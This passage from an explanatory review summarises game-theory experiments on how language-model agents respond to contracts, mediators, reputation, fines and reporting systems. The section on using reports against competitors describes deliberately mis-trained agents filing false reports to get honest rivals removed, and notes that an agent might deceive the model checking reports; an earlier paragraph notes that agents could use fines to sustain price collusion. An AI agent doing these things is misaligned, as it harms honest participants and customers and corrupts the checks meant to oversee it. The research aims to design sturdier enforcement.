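| Always punishes detected defections | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

Almost all of the benefit came from punishing the right actions. Adjusting how often to punish made little difference when all the agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting. The adjustment saved money against opponents that ignored the fines, but those opponents then faced fewer fines. An opponent can therefore gain by not changing its behavior, much like the inflexible agents in Stastny and colleagues' study.

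The method also avoids part of the selection problem because agents learn only how to act in the game, while a formula decides whether they punish. In Tang and colleagues' public goods game, five agents can each contribute 1 to a fund that triples the total and divides it equally. Each contribution returns 0.6 to the contributor, a net loss of 0.4. If the other four always fine a defector, any fine above 0.1 each makes contributing the better choice, whatever the others contribute, so universal defection is no longer an equilibrium. In the simulations, the agents cooperated fully once the fine was at least 0.3, even when punishing cost as much as 1.4.

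Tying punishment to harm makes an arbitrary taboo, such as one against eating a harmless berry, less likely. But the agent measures only harm to itself. A firm using this method would treat a rival's price cut as a defection, because the cut lowers the firm's own profit. If firms could fine one another, they could use the method to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

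## Do language-model agents use enforcement well?

In experiments, language models have used contracts, mediators and repeated play fairly well. They have been much worse at fining one another, and some have used a reporting system to get rid of honest competitors. Researchers can compare how the same model behaves under different kinds of enforcement because it can play a game from a written description of the rules, without any training for it.

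### Four mechanisms compared

Tewolde and colleagues tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. They told each model to maximise its own points. Besides the running dilemma, the models played three other games:

- **Public goods game.** Three players each decide whether to put 1 into a fund, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three. Each gets 1.5 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does.
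- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, each gets that amount. Otherwise both get the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. Each player wants to undercut the other, which leads both down to 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Each gets 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. The second player always gains by not sharing, so the first has no reason to invest.

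The table puts the average payoffs on a common scale, where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 means that everyone cooperates.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
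| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Without a mechanism, five of the models nearly always defected, but the other, GPT-4o, which was the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

Equilibrium theory does not predict this ranking, because it allows a score of 0 as well as 1 under every mechanism. Universal defection is an equilibrium under all of them, and cooperation can be one too. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem covers every mechanism in the table except the thinner reputation record, for which they prove only that cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. The theorem also assumes that players see the whole history, but the models saw only the last three rounds, and for these shorter histories the proof again gives only a Nash equilibrium. Three rounds are still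 enough to deter defection in the running dilemma, where two rounds of punishment suffice at δ = 0.8.

Mediators and contracts had an advantage because the experiment used a vote to remove part of the selection problem. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, the players voted, and only the winning proposal went forward. The players then had a single plan to accept or refuse, while players in a repeated game have to guess each other's plans. Tewolde and colleagues used a vote because showing the models every proposal at once would have created a severe coordination problem.

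Most proposed contracts were sound, making cooperation weakly dominant in 94% of cases in the public goods game and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma. In most games, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70% to 90% of the time.

The contracts could also be very unequal. In the public goods game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 that each player gets when everyone defects. Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78, more than the 1.5 that each player gets from full cooperation. Both averages varied widely between repeats, but they fit the theoretical result that a contract can secure cooperation while giving one side most of the gain.

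### Why reputation helped so little

Under the reputation mechanism, every model except the two versions of Gemini defected in 50% to 100% of first rounds in the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before anyone had a record. The models then defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. Bad records can therefore spread, as they do under the scoring rule.

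The fuller record should have prevented this by showing whom a partner had defected against, but average payoffs were lower with it than with the thinner record. The models also cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

Reputation did much better in a stag hunt that Tewolde and colleagues added for comparison. It raised average payoffs from 3.7 to at least 4.9 out of 5, while contracts raised them only to 4.3. Hunting stag together is already an equilibrium in a single round, so players only need reassurance from each other's records, and nobody has to punish.

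The models also responded little to how long a relationship was likely to last. In the running dilemma, grim trigger requires 43% confidence when δ is 0.7 and 11% when δ is 0.9. Experienced human players cooperate much more after a change of this kind. The models' average payoff barely changed under repetition, from 1.86 to 1.84, and fell from 1.54 to 1.32 under the thinner reputation record.

### When better-scoring models take over

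Tewolde and colleagues then simulated what would happen if users switched to the models that earned more. The models started with equal shares of the population, and replicator dynamics adjusted the shares over 1,000 steps. The average score rose from 0.59 to 0.99 with repetition, 0.70 to 1.00 with mediators, and 0.80 to almost 1.00 with contracts. Without a mechanism, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

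Payoffs rose in this simulation because the mix of models changed, not because any model learned to play better. With mediators, GPT-4o scored 0.24 and Qwen3-30B 0.58 because they often failed to delegate, while the other four models scored between 0.76 and 0.87. When only one player delegates, a typical mediator defects on that player's behalf, so the two weaker models also lowered their partners' scores. As those two models became less common, the other four met more partners who delegated, and their payoffs approached those of full cooperation.

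The test leaves out reputation, because partners changed every round and there was no fixed payoff for each pairing. It also includes only six unchanging models, so no new model designed to exploit the survivors could enter. The equal starting shares favoured cooperation. Most of the six models cooperated under these mechanisms, so cooperation probably began above the share it needs to spread. The simulation therefore doesn't show that cooperative models could spread among established defectors.

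### Paying to punish

Contracts and mediators carry out their own penalties. When agents have to pay for punishment themselves, the results are much less consistent.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven copies of the same model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined a group and contributed up to 20 tokens to the group's fund, which grew by 60% and was split equally among its members. In the group with sanctions, an agent could then spend tokens on other members, and each token spent either gave a member 1 token or took away 3. An agent earned 40 tokens per round if nobody contributed or punished, and 52 if everyone contributed fully.

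The last column of the table is an estimate of how much fines reduced the average payoff. Each token contributed adds 0.6 to the total and rewards only move tokens between members, so if the payoff is lower than contributions alone would produce, the difference must come from fines.

| Model | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Fines per reward | Average payoff | Lost to fines |
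|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 46.8 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 48.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 41.4 | 7.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 39.8 | 3.4 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 37.0 | 10.6 |

GPT-4o-mini contributed slightly more than GPT-4o but earned much less, because fines used up most of the gain. People in the 2006 experiment that inspired this design contributed about as much as Llama-3.3-70B, but they imposed 1.66 fines for every reward, while all the models gave more rewards than fines.

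It is unclear whether the threat of a fine sustained the contributions. In a group of seven, contributing all 20 tokens lowers an agent's payoff by about 15.4. A free rider fined once by each of the other six would lose 18, so even light punishment could deter free riding. But GPT-4o hardly ever fined anyone and still contributed. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether such models respond to deterrence or simply favour friendly exchanges.

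The subtitle of their paper attributes free riding to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The o1-mini agents did free ride, as 69% of their contributions were 5 tokens or less. But in Tewolde and colleagues' newer set of models, those without reasoning defected in single-round dilemmas just as the reasoning models did.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, compared punishment across six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. Four agents played ten rounds, and each agent received 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to the shared fund returned 0.4 tokens to every player. An agent could spend 1 token to fine another agent 3 tokens. The last column shows how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

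| Billions of parameters | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

Punishment did not raise contributions at any size. In the human data that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final-round contributions from 3.0 to 15.2.

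At three model sizes, agents that contributed more were also punished more, as in some human societies. Revenge doesn't explain this, because being fined in one round had almost no connection with fining others in the next. Two of the three models also fined high contributors more in the first round, when there were no earlier fines to avenge.

Teo advises caution about these results. The software that read the models' replies recorded a zero when it could not find a number, so the models may have punished more than was recorded. The pattern of who was fined also changed with the wording of the instructions and reversed in the largest model, which fined low contributors more. Teo therefore treats this pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication. Results from a single family of small models are also weak evidence about larger ones.

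A wider comparison found a similar result, though. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) finds that the option to punish lowered contributions in four of nine models. Contributions fell furthest in the models that punished most (correlation −0.84) and stayed steady in the two that never punished. The correlation alone can't show whether fines reduced contributions or low contributions led to fines.

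Exclusion had little effect on behaviour either. In *Behavior is Not Enough* (Muralidharan, Kwak and An, 2026), twelve agents played a public goods game in groups of four and rated one another after each round. Agents with better ratings had more influence over who joined their next group, and the community could expel agents with very poor ratings. The experiment used GPT-4o-mini and three smaller models.

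The ratings identified low contributors, who then had fewer chances to start a group. But those agents hardly raised their contributions afterwards, and the community expelled fewer than 1% of agents. Even a well-targeted sanction can't deter agents that don't take it into account. Talking before each round was much more effective at getting low contributors to contribute more.

### Using reports against competitors

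Some agents respond to an enforcement system by using it against their rivals. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated marketing agents competing for attention, chatbots competing for users and fishing fleets sharing a lake. Each setting had rules, such as a ban on deceptive product claims, and agents could report anyone who broke them. Under the simplest system, any report permanently removed its target.

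Ye and Steinhardt trained half the agents on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. These agents broke the rules more often than the other half, and in the marketing and chatbot settings they also filed many false reports. In those two settings, the system removed compliant agents almost as fast as violators.

In the fishing setting, the same badly trained agents reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by the agents' incentives. A fleet that overfishes harms the others, so they gain by reporting it. In the other two settings, an agent gains from removing any competitor, honest or not. Reporting also doesn't lower an agent's own reward there, so an agent that cares only about that reward should report every rival at once, and honest reporting is not an equilibrium among such agents.

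Ye and Steinhardt then had a small language model check each report. This improved results everywhere, but an agent could keep filing false reports without penalty. Removing any agent whose report failed the check solved that problem but also punished honest mistakes.

Their other systems give each agent a reliability score. If v of an agent's reports have passed the check and f have failed, the score is (2 + v)/(3 + v + f), which starts at 2/3. Each report adds its author's score to a total for the accused, and a check takes place only when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a poor record needs others to report the accused too.

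Under this formula, an agent can mix true and false reports and keep a moderate score. The escalating version counts each false report as more failures than the last, for example 3 for the first, 6 for the second and 9 for the third. The table shows the score of an agent that has filed only false reports.

| False reports | Plain score | Escalating score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
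| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

When agents have each made three false reports, it takes seven more reports from such agents to trigger a check, compared with two under the plain formula. Each agent would need 17 accurate reports to bring its score back to 0.5, rather than 2.

The next table shows how well each system separated violators from compliant agents when the violators were the badly trained models. Removing agents at random would score 1.

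| System | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove anyone reported | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
| Also remove authors of false reports | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| Reliability scores | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| Reliability scores with escalating penalties | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

Ye and Steinhardt also ran each setting with agents whose prompts told them to win at all costs or to abuse the reports. Escalating penalties came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations of setting and prompt. Removing agents that filed false reports often worked best against those told to abuse the reports, because they filed so many of them. But it did worse than random removal in the chatbot setting above.

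Under the escalating formula, honest agents in a longer-lived community would slowly lose influence along with dishonest ones unless old mistakes expired. An agent whose reports are right 95% of the time would have a score of about 0.54 after 200 reports, but only 0.20 after 1,000. Simulations of 15 rounds are too short to show this decline. Ye and Steinhardt also acknowledge that a more sophisticated agent might deceive the model that checks the reports.

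### Stuck in a bad equilibrium, or in none

Agents that earn little may be in a bad equilibrium, or they may not be in an equilibrium at all. In the second case, at least one agent is making a mistake it could correct on its own. A payoff below an agent's minmax level is a sign of the second case, since no equilibrium gives an agent less than that.

The o3-mini agents in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' experiment averaged 37.0 per round, although any of them could have secured 40 by joining the group without sanctions and contributing nothing. At least in the single run available, they cannot have been in a bad equilibrium, because in equilibrium each agent earns at least what it could secure on its own.

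Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, provide a clearer test with newer models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20 and Qwen3-235B. They chose models that developers might plausibly run in large numbers. In the game, six players start with 40 units each, and in each of ten rounds, every player adds 0, 2 or 4 units to a common pool. If the final total is below 120, everyone loses their remaining units with probability p. The threat comes from the rules, since players cannot punish one another.

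Everyone contributing nothing is an equilibrium when p is below 1. When p is at least 1/2, there are also equilibria in which the group reaches exactly 120, for example with each player contributing 20 units. The table compares four outcomes at p = 0.7.

| What each player contributes | Expected payoff | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 20, and the group reaches the target | 20 | Yes |
| Nothing | 12 | Yes, a bad one |
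| 18, and the group misses the target | 6.6 | No |
| 36, and the group overshoots the target | 4 | No |

Groups of six Qwen3-235B copies typically behaved as in the third row. They contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so they missed a target that one more round of contributions would have met. Groups of Grok 4.20 copies were closer to the fourth row and kept contributing after the target was met. When p was above 1/2 but below 1, both kinds of group usually earned less than if nobody had contributed.

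The other three models did much better at high risk, contributing about 20 units each. But they contributed about the same when the risk was only 10%, although contributing nothing would have given each player 36 instead of 20. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about 20 units even at zero risk, when the pool protected nothing. Their behaviour therefore matches a good equilibrium at high risk but is not a response to the threat.

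Great caution could explain contributions at 10% risk, but not at zero risk. When the instructions said that only the player's own payoff mattered, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite almost stopped contributing at zero risk but still contributed about 20 units at 10%. Under these instructions, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and 20 units at high risk.

Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five partners that followed fixed rules. The models played the best reply in only 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best reply was to contribute 20 units. When asked separately, three models could usually identify the strategy with the higher payoff at a given risk, but their contributions hardly changed with the answer.

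A fixed habit can also fail when different models play together. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but five copies with one Qwen3-235B agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen3-235B's stopping in the last round is not part of any equilibrium in which the group reaches the target, so this is not strictly miscoordination. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case closer to the definition, in which one agent in a team divides up the work while another expects to debate and merge complete answers. Either plan would work if every agent followed it.

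Replacing low earners with high earners doesn't reliably solve these problems. In Huynh and colleagues' game, agents who contribute less earn more than others in their group, whether or not the group succeeds. The model that contributed least therefore did best when they simulated selection in a population of six agents. At 90% risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30, where agents met in changing groups, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 50% and 90% risk.
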